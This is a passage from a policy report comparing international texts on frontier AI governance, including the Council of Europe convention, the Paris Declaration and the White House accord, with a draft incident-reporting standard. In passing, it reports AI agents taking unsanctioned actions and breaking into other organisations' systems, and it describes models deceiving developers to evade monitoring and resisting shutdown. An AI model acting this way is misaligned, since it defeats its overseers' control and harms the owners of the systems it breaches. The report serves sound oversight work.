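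The third exclusion covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some frontier testing might interfere in this way. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A closed laboratory test that reveals a model's skill with pathogens probably would not, since the test harms nobody.

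Once a developer releases a model, the explanatory report brings its design and development back within the treaty. The larger gap concerns models that are never released. A developer's staff might use such a model for months, or a thief might copy it, and the developer could argue that it had never made the model available.

The treaty also doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A reviewer could reasonably argue that an AI-assisted biological attack would violate the right to life, and that Article 16 therefore covers the risk. The explanatory report comes closest to addressing loss of control in a passage about AI systems that make decisions affecting people's rights. Where appropriate, such a system should have limits that it can't override and should respond to its human operator. The passage would help someone whose benefits claim an AI system had refused, but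 it would only weakly support a finding about a model that resists shutdown.

### HUDERIA, the risk-assessment method

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. A team using HUDERIA analyses the system's context, consults the people it may affect, assesses the possible harms and writes a plan to reduce them. The team repeats the assessment as the technology and its uses change. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* gives the example of a hiring system that is found to be biased against some groups. The plan might then be to adjust the algorithm or add human oversight.

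The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as stand-alone guidance that has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the convention. Public bodies and companies can use it to examine a single AI system, but, like the company codes, it has no criteria for the government itself.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026, the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, had signed it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026.

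A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories. France, Germany and Italy do not appear separately on the list of signatories, so this is true only if the EU's signature counts for them. Under EU law, agreements the EU concludes bind its member states.

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The EU has ratified it but isn't a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. If all four came in mid-December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027, and the first reports could come as late as April 2029, when frontier AI will have changed a great deal.

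Five of the eleven outside states that helped negotiate the treaty have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and South Korea, which took no part in the negotiations, could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite them.

American ratification might also change less than it seems. A federal country can reserve the right to limit its obligations on matters that its constitution leaves to its states. If the United States did so, the federal government would only have to inform the states about the treaty and encourage them to act on those matters. The main American laws on frontier developers are state laws, so a reviewer could find that the federal government had never promised to maintain the most relevant rules.

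### UNESCO's questionnaire

In 2021, all 193 countries that then belonged to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. China was among them. The Recommendation isn't binding, but much of it sets out what governments should do about subjects such as data, education, health and gender equality. One of its principles is that people should not hand life-and-death decisions over to AI systems.

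UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology turns the Recommendation into questions for governments. The questions cover five dimensions: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. One legal question is whether the country has a data protection law. The answers to other questions are statistics, such as how many people use the internet. By 2025, more than 60 countries had started or finished the assessment, though some had not yet published a report.

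The answers are easy to check, which is an advantage over the OECD Principles. But the questions measure how ready a country is to use AI ethically, so a government could answer them all well without having anyone who could evaluate a frontier model. The exercise is also closer to an assisted self-assessment than to a peer review, because a country usually carries it out with UNESCO's help and other governments don't examine the result.

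### The opposite weakness

The three texts have nearly the opposite strengths to those of the company codes.

| Test | OECD Principles | Council of Europe convention | UNESCO Recommendation and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Governments, in the second half | Governments | Mostly governments |
| Assessability | Low, with no agreed criteria | Moderate for oversight bodies, low for risk management | High for many questions |
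| Severe risks | General safety and the ability to override a system | Not named | Little beyond general principles |
| Acceptance | The United States and most other wealthy democracies, but not China | One ratification; China absent | Very broad, including China |
| Upkeep | Revised once in five years | Amendments need every party's acceptance | Questions easier to change than the Recommendation |

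Article 16 covers testing before release, and the OECD's wording on overriding a system is more direct than anything in the Hiroshima code. But none of the three texts specifies which dangerous capabilities a government should test for, who should see the results or what to do if the results are bad. The Seoul commitments and the EU code cover at least some of this, but as duties of the developer.

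UNESCO's broad membership is also of limited help because the United States was outside the organisation in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Could a short annex fill the gap?

Governments could keep one of these texts and attach a page or two on frontier AI. The convention is the easiest example, because its articles already have places for the missing content.

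| Existing provision | Possible addition for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Testing "where appropriate" (Article 16) | Testing is always required for the most capable models, and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. |
| An oversight body with the necessary powers (Article 26) | The body sees the results before release, and can demand more tests or delay the release. |
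| Research is mostly excluded (Article 3) | The duties begin during training and cover models that only the developer's staff use. |
| Periodic reports (Article 24) | Each government reports which tests its authority examined, what they found and what it did next. |

With these additions, a government could no longer meet its duty by citing a voluntary pledge. A reviewer could ask for the last three sets of test results and check what officials had done with them.

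Drafters would still have to decide which models count as the most capable. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations. Some researchers want to revise the threshold every year, and others every couple of months. The annex should therefore name a body to set the threshold instead of specifying a number.

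Tying a ban on release to a single test score would also be risky. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer exam questions about viruses perfectly and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The annex could instead require the authority to explain its decision, so that reviewers could judge the reasoning.

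An amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, and the drafters intended amendments mainly for small, technical changes. A separate protocol would be more suitable, and the preamble allows for "further instruments", but a protocol would bind only the governments that ratified it. The convention is not yet in force, so governments would probably have to wait for that and then start again with the protocol.

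The OECD Principles would be faster to fix, since OECD members have already revised them once. An annex to them would cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and much of the EU, but would not legally bind any of them. However, OECD members normally decide by consensus, so the American government would have to agree to a text about overseeing its own AI developers.

China would be missing from an OECD annex too, but in 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, along with their recommendations to governments. That was before the 2024 revision, and endorsing general principles is much easier than accepting a duty to delay a model's release. Still, Chinese diplomats would find the format familiar.

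UNESCO could add a few questions on frontier AI to its assessment without reopening the Recommendation. One could be whether a country without a frontier developer can obtain a foreign developer's test results. The answers would reveal little about oversight in the United States or China.

None of these routes would bring in both countries. Governments could partly solve this by writing the annex as a separate text that different groups can adopt word for word. OECD members could attach it to the Principles, parties to the convention could turn it into a protocol, and China could endorse the same wording through the G20 or the UN. Reviewers would then have the same criteria for every country, even though countries had accepted them through different routes.

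## The common standards promised in 2026

Somebody would still have to write a shared annex. In the second half of 2026, governments and AI companies promised several times to write common standards for frontier AI, after AI agents from leading developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody has published a finished standard yet, but the promises show which governments and companies are willing to work together, and how much they expect governments to do themselves.

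### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The Call remained open to other leaders, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, counted 21 countries and the EU a day later. The names published on 21 September included no one from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France or Japan.

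The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards", share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help and trusted evaluations.
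- UN member states should explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is a little confused, because a company can't make testing mandatory for itself. It implies that governments have a duty to legislate, which the signatories didn't spell out. The institution in the third request resembles the Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, but the leaders asked only that governments "explore" it.

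The Call has no timetable and doesn't specify what the common standards should contain. A reviewer could ask what a signatory had done to coordinate the standards, but sending an official to two meetings would probably be an acceptable answer.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

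The United States and China did not sign, and neither did the EU or Germany, which had both supported the Call. Among US developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon did not. No Chinese developer signed.

The signatories' main promise is to work on "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". The framework would build on existing ones and include common technical standards and testing methods that keep up with the models. The declaration covers severe risks better than most earlier texts. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, which the Seoul ministers left out, and loss of control, which the Hiroshima code leaves out.

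Developers also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The Council of Europe's convention largely excludes models at those stages. The signatories also acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards out of a model once its weights are public.

The declaration doesn't name anyone to write the framework, and it sets no deadline. The signatories mention that existing networks could help make test results comparable, including the international network of AI institutes that published testing guidance in July. The United States belongs to that network, so American officials could help with a framework that their government hasn't endorsed.

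If governments agreed on risk thresholds in the framework, Seoul signatories based in those countries, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, should align their own thresholds with the agreed ones, but Google and Meta wouldn't have to.

The signatories also agreed to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository. Reviewers could then compare what different countries' institutes had tested. But the promise doesn't cover sensitive findings. Suppose a national institute runs nine evaluations on reliability and three on pathogens and cyberattacks. It could keep its promise by publishing only the nine, and reviewers would learn nothing about severe risks. There are good reasons not to publish a test that describes how a model helps to make a pathogen, but the institute could still report how many evaluations it had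 withheld, which risks they covered and which officials had received them.

### The White House accord

The American government has a separate agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Declaration.

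The accord is two pages long and voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and this should cover risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. A separate internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should also check it. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

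This structure is sensible, and banks use something similar. But as Mascellino describes it, the auditor reports to the company's board, whereas the EU code requires developers to send a report on each model to a public authority. A reviewer visiting Washington could find that all six companies had excellent auditors but that no official had read their findings.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) and other reports. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quote a sentence saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". They also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist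 at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan was more positive and thought the accord left room for innovation in both safety and capabilities.

The accord has at least moved quickly. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

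The companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check, which is a slightly odd order. The White House called the standards "minimum internal standards", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six auditors could apply six different standards, and good reports on different companies would be hard to compare. The companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly and establish shared standards and best practices, so they may fix this later. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

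### The federal testing framework

The White House has another text that might be more useful to a reviewer, but hasn't published it. The text is a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Officials settled on it in early August, when they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy. The White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

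This framework covers what the government does with a model, which is close to what a peer review would examine. It might specify when officials see a model, which tests they run and what happens if the results are bad, or it might leave all of that to negotiation with each company. Foreign reviewers would need to read the framework before they could judge a country against it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. That would justify withholding the questions, but not withholding the rules about who runs the tests and who acts on the results.

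### A standards authority run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to reporting by The Information that Stan summarises. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports don't include how it would enforce the standards.

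The companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules, while the new authority would have no government oversight. The companies originally wanted federal oversight but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

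The authority could still produce the most detailed standards of any group here, because its founders know how frontier models work and could begin without waiting for a treaty. It could also solve the problem of six auditors using six standards. But like companies on other standards committees, the founders would have an incentive to favour requirements they already meet. They would also have no obvious reason to write duties for governments.

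If a government adopted the authority's standards in its own rules, reviewers could ask how officials decided the standards were strict enough and whether those officials had ever requested a change.

### British best practice

The United Kingdom signed the Paris Declaration and is working on the technical detail. In October its AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which explains how it will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute argues that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development, and that several existing risk management practices haven't kept up.

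The institute has tested frontier models for three years, so its advice should be well informed. But it writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Its best practices would describe what developers should do, and a reviewer would still need another text to establish whether the British government had to ensure they did it.

The institute lists an American government centre, which recently added "super intelligence" to its name, as a partner. Technical staff in the two countries are therefore still cooperating, even though their governments have signed different texts.

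### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has backed a different kind of institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Brookings circulated a briefing that month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The agreement is to found an organisation, which would still have to decide whether to write a safety standard. It could let China help negotiate a standard from the beginning, which neither Paris nor Washington has offered. The danger is that China's partners and America's partners will each write a standard, and each group will review only its own members.

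### Which countries should write the first version?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), published before any of these promises, compares three groups that might work on standards for frontier AI. The first consists of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a leaders' statement from the 2024 summit. The second includes the United States, China and possibly other Seoul signatories. The third is open to countries worldwide. Fort says the three groups could work at the same time, with AI safety institutes keeping the results consistent.

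The first group would probably be the fastest, because its members already agree on a lot. But it has split. Of the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed in Paris. The United States is working mainly with its own companies. Even if the remaining countries wrote a good standard, they couldn't use it to review American oversight without American consent.

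A group built around the United States and China would include the governments responsible for most of the leading developers. It might need only a short text, since the two governments wouldn't have to accommodate dozens of others. They agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump told reporters a few days later, as Rugaber and colleagues report, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Given that view, he is unlikely to invite Chinese officials to examine how his government supervises American AI companies.

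There seems to be more agreement about content. The World Internet Conference's November report, which had many Chinese contributors, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. It also calls for safety commitments that others can check and compare over time. Most of this would fit easily in the Paris framework. But the report doesn't represent any government's position, and the two governments could accept all these practices and still refuse to let each other check them.

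A worldwide group would give a standard the most legitimacy, especially in countries that use frontier models but don't develop them. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Negotiations would probably be slow, judging by how long governments took to agree on reviews under the UN's anti-corruption convention.

There is a tradeoff between speed and acceptance, but the size of the group doesn't fully explain the difference in speed. The White House task force had dates within ten weeks of the accord, while the nine governments in Paris announced none in their declaration. The task force has a chair, a charter and a short list of companies to call. The Paris signatories could give a few officials the same job without waiting for more countries to join.

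The FATF's history is a good argument for starting with a small group, since its standard spread from a few founders to most of the world. But those founders included the United States and other major financial centres. A group without either the United States or China would have much less leverage, so it should expect to change its standard when they join. It could make this easier by using the first version only to review its own members and setting a date to revisit it.

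### What a reviewer could ask a government

Only the Paris Declaration contains published duties that a reviewer could check a government against, and even those are thin.

| Text or project | What it asks of a government | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Develop and coordinate common standards | Whether the government has taken part |
| Paris Declaration | Oversee safety standards, publish some findings, protect whistleblowers | Whether the standards, authority, findings and reporting channels exist |
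| White House accord | No stated duty to regulate | Whether officials follow up on the companies' promises |
| Federal testing framework | Unpublished | Nothing, until the White House releases it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nothing, as planned | Whether a government relies on its standards, and why |
| UK best-practice work | Nothing directly | Whether officials use the advice when they supervise developers |

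The clearest promise is that policy makers will offer whistleblowers, including employees, secure and confidential channels to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A reviewer could ask for each channel's address, the law that protects those who use it and the number of reports it has received. A government would break this promise if an engineer could lose their job for reporting a hidden safety failure.

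The duty to oversee safety standards matters more but is harder to interpret. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. Because the signatories include companies as well as governments, a government could argue that the commitment only requires companies to comply. A reviewer could reasonably reply that it also requires a national authority to establish or recognise the standards and oversee compliance.

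The word "recognised" helps some countries and creates a loophole for others. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer and could sensibly recognise standards written elsewhere instead of drafting its own. But a government with several developers could recognise ISO/IEC 42001, or the standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write, and claim that it had nothing more to do.

The United Kingdom would be an interesting first case. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Under the declaration, a reviewer could ask how the British government ensures "strict compliance" when its main technical body can't insist on seeing the model. The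 government could answer that leading developers have given the institute access anyway. The reviewer should then ask what officials could do if a developer stopped giving access.

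## One duty under every candidate: reporting serious incidents

The Paris Declaration also calls for governments and companies to share information about serious AI incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers. A government can't respond to an incident it never hears about, and other countries may need a warning. Most of the candidate texts cover incidents or something close to them, so this duty is a fair way to compare what a reviewer could conclude from each.

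### What each text requires

In action 4 of the Hiroshima code, the G7 asks developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with industry, governments, civil society and academia. In action 2, it also asks them to watch for incidents after release and encourages them to keep records of reported ones. The code does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so a developer that waited a year to tell its government could still claim to be working towards responsible reporting.

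The questionnaire that goes with the code, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, covers whether a company can receive and share incident reports, which groups it shares them with and whether it documents its response. Companies can choose whether to describe when staff must tell senior managers or outsiders about an incident. The OECD doesn't ask how many incidents a company had or how quickly it reported them. A company could tick "Reporting to regulatory authorities as relevant" without having sent a report.

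The Seoul commitments, which AGORA reproduces, don't contain the word "incident." Companies promise "to work toward information sharing" and to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. Their promise to share sensitive details with home governments applies only to how they carry out the commitments, so a company might reasonably decide that the promise doesn't cover a break-in by one of its models.

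Under two ISO/IEC 42001 controls, an organisation documents a plan for telling users about incidents and gives outsiders a way to report harm. An auditor can check that both exist. But the organisation has to work out for itself which authorities it must notify.

The Council of Europe's convention deals with past harm mainly by requiring measures to monitor for adverse effects and to document both actual and potential ones (Article 16). A government could do this with compulsory incident reports, but it could also use inspections or complaints from the public.

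In the Paris Declaration, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. This coverage is good because it includes events in which nobody has been hurt yet. But the declaration doesn't define a serious incident or set a deadline, and the signatories promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

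The EU code of practice is far more detailed. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Commitment 9, a developer must report to the EU's AI Office within a set time after learning that its model was involved in an incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
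- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. The first report includes the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease companies' legal concerns about reporting.

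In November 2025 the European Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk uses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the article's deadlines, including ten days to report a death, and its useful rule that the first report may be incomplete.

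### Fifteen days or seventy-two hours

American states have passed their own reporting laws.

| Law | Ordinary deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the ordinary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
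| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The California details come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois deadlines, and the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* lists the recipients of incident reports there. New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

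The laws also count their deadlines from different moments. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If engineers have good reason to believe on 1 March that a model is deceiving them, and confirm it on 8 March, New York's deadline would be 4 March, but in California the developer could argue that it had until 23 March.

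The definitions matter even more than the deadlines. California counts four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
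- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a developer following the EU code has five days to report it. California doesn't require a report for the theft alone. But if a model deceives its developer in the way California describes, the developer must report it there even if engineers stop the model before it does any damage. New York has the same category, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the EU code, this deception would probably be only a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The code sets no separate deadline for near misses, although developers should include data on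 them when they are connected to a serious incident.

Break-ins are the most awkward case. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Under the EU code, such a break-in would be reportable if it was serious. In California it probably wouldn't be, unless it caused catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the law covers. A reviewer might therefore find that California enforced its law perfectly but rarely heard about the kind of incident that alarmed other governments in 2026.

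The sources agree more on the core of the definition. The AI Act's definition, on another page from the Future of Life Institute, covers incidents and malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms. The OECD's draft definition, described in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, also covers both direct and indirect causes, and lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property or the environment. The World Internet Conference's November report uses an almost identical definition but leaves out the environment. Negotiators could probably agree on these harms fairly quickly and spend their time on incidents that have not yet caused harm.

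### A law without staff, and staff without a law

Sardova and Ostrand are two invented countries, each with four frontier developers. Sardova's law requires developers to report every serious incident within 48 hours and sets a large fine for missing the deadline. Last year the developers sent 30 reports to an office in the interior ministry. The office has no technical staff, and nobody has read the reports.

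Ostrand has no law requiring developers to report incidents. Its AI institute employs 80 people. Three of the four developers voluntarily report incidents to the institute, and the fourth tells it nothing. Last year the three reported 11. After one of these incidents, the institute persuaded a developer to restrict a model and warned the country's hospitals about a weakness in their software.

Real governments have milder versions of both problems. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That isn't evidence of failure, since the law doesn't take effect until January and fees on developers will fund the office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter also worried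 about staffing. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and held up the UK's institute as a model for recruiting, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

| Text | What a reviewer could conclude about Sardova | What a reviewer could conclude about Ostrand |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and OECD questionnaire | Developers share incidents with the authorities. Nothing about the unread reports. | Three developers share incidents and one apparently doesn't. Nothing about the institute's work. |
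| Seoul commitments | Developers may be sharing some sensitive details with their home government. | The same, for three developers. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified developers have procedures for incidents. | The same. |
| EU code of practice | Developers report faster than the code requires. Nothing about the office. | Reviewers can check each developer's reports against the deadlines. Nothing about the institute. |
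| Council of Europe convention | The law is probably an adequate measure on paper, but the office lacks the expertise and resources that Article 26 requires. | The institute has expertise and resources but may lack the necessary powers. Voluntary reporting might be acceptable. |
| Paris Declaration | Companies report to the government, but officials can't share timely information that they haven't read. | Information reaches the government and the hospitals, though one developer is missing. |

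Reviewers could firmly criticize Sardova's office only under the convention, even though anyone who visited would see the problem within an hour. Under the four company texts, Sardova would look at least as good as Ostrand, and under the EU code it would look better.

A reviewer using the Paris Declaration could criticise Sardova less strongly, because the declaration's signatories only recognised the value of sharing information. Ostrand might do rather well in that review, even though a developer could stop cooperating at any time.

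### A draft recommendation

A standard modelled on the FATF's would let reviewers judge the law and its results separately, as they do with banks' reports of suspicious transactions under Recommendation 20. In the draft below, words in italics come from existing texts and the rest is new.

| Part | Draft text | Source of the words in italics |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Countries should require frontier developers, *by law*, to *report promptly* to a competent authority when they know, or have *reasonable grounds to suspect*, that one of their models was involved in a serious incident. The authority should act on what it learns. | FATF Recommendation 20 |
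| Criterion 1: incidents | The duty covers deaths, *serious harm to a person's health*, *serious and irreversible disruption* of critical infrastructure, and any *serious cybersecurity breach*. It also covers *loss of control of a frontier model* and the use of *deceptive techniques* against its developer, even if nobody is harmed. | EU code for the first sentence, California for the second |
| Criterion 2: deadlines | Developers send a first report within *seventy-two hours* of having a *reasonable belief* that an incident occurred, and *within 24 hours* if there is *an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury*. The first report may be *incomplete*. | New York, California and Article 73 of the AI Act |
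| Criterion 3: follow-up | Developers send updates *at least every four weeks* and finish with *a root cause analysis*. They report every *near miss* at least once every three months. | EU code |
| Criterion 4: the authority | The authority has the *powers, expertise and resources* to *review* every report. A qualified official reads each one within a working day, and can demand records and order the developer to restrict the model. | Council of Europe convention and California |
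| Criterion 5: warnings | The authority shares *timely information* with other governments whose people may be at risk, in a common format and with protection for secrets. | Paris Declaration |

Most of the first two criteria already existed in other texts, though no single text combined them. The important addition to the first is that loss of control counts even if no one is injured. California requires a death or bodily injury, so a reviewer would have nothing to check when a loss of control happened to harm no one.

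The third criterion adds regular reports of near misses. Developers might object that frontier models produce many odd events, most of which cause no harm. Reporting near misses in quarterly batches would keep the work manageable, and officials could ask for more detail on the worrying events.

Drafters would have to invent most of the fourth criterion. California's office must review developers' reports, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review. The EU code sets deadlines for developers but none for the AI Office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found little guidance on how to design the institutions behind AI incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make. One working day is therefore a guess, and a small authority may need longer for routine reports.

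Governments could start with the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* for the common format in the fifth criterion. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident and leaves each country free to decide how to respond. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) wanted the AI Act's incident rules for high-risk systems to follow the OECD framework where possible.

Governments would find it harder to agree on sharing reports with each other than on the format. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention other countries. Even sharing between American states needs some work. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators.

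### Whether anyone acts on the reports

The draft also needs a question about effectiveness: how far does the authority use incident reports to limit harm and prevent similar incidents? It resembles the FATF's question about whether investigators use financial intelligence. Reviewers could answer it with five kinds of evidence:

- the number of reports, the share that arrived late and the time staff took to read them;
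- a random sample of case files, from the first report to the final decision;
- changes that developers made afterwards, and whether the same failure happened again;
- warnings that the authority sent to others, and what the recipients did with them;
- incidents that reviewers learned about elsewhere but the authority had never heard of.

The last item matters because a country with no reports could have very safe developers or developers that don't report incidents. Under the EU code, developers should look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and reviewers could search the same places. They could also ask another government whether it had received a report from the same developer. If a developer told the EU about a stolen model but its home government knew nothing, the home government would need to explain why.

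Foreign reviewers might have trouble seeing the case files. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 its emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The summary could show how many incidents the office had reviewed, but probably not whether its decisions about them were sensible. Reviewers would need to read at least a few redacted files during the country visit.

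Sardova meets the first criterion but only part of the second, because its 48-hour deadline is too slow when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would meet the third only if its law also required updates, a root cause analysis and near-miss reports. It fails the fourth and fifth. Reviewers might rate it partially compliant but would have to rate its effectiveness low. Ostrand would probably be non-compliant, because it has no law, but its effectiveness could be moderate. The institute did useful work on the incidents it knew about, but nobody can tell how much it missed at the fourth developer.

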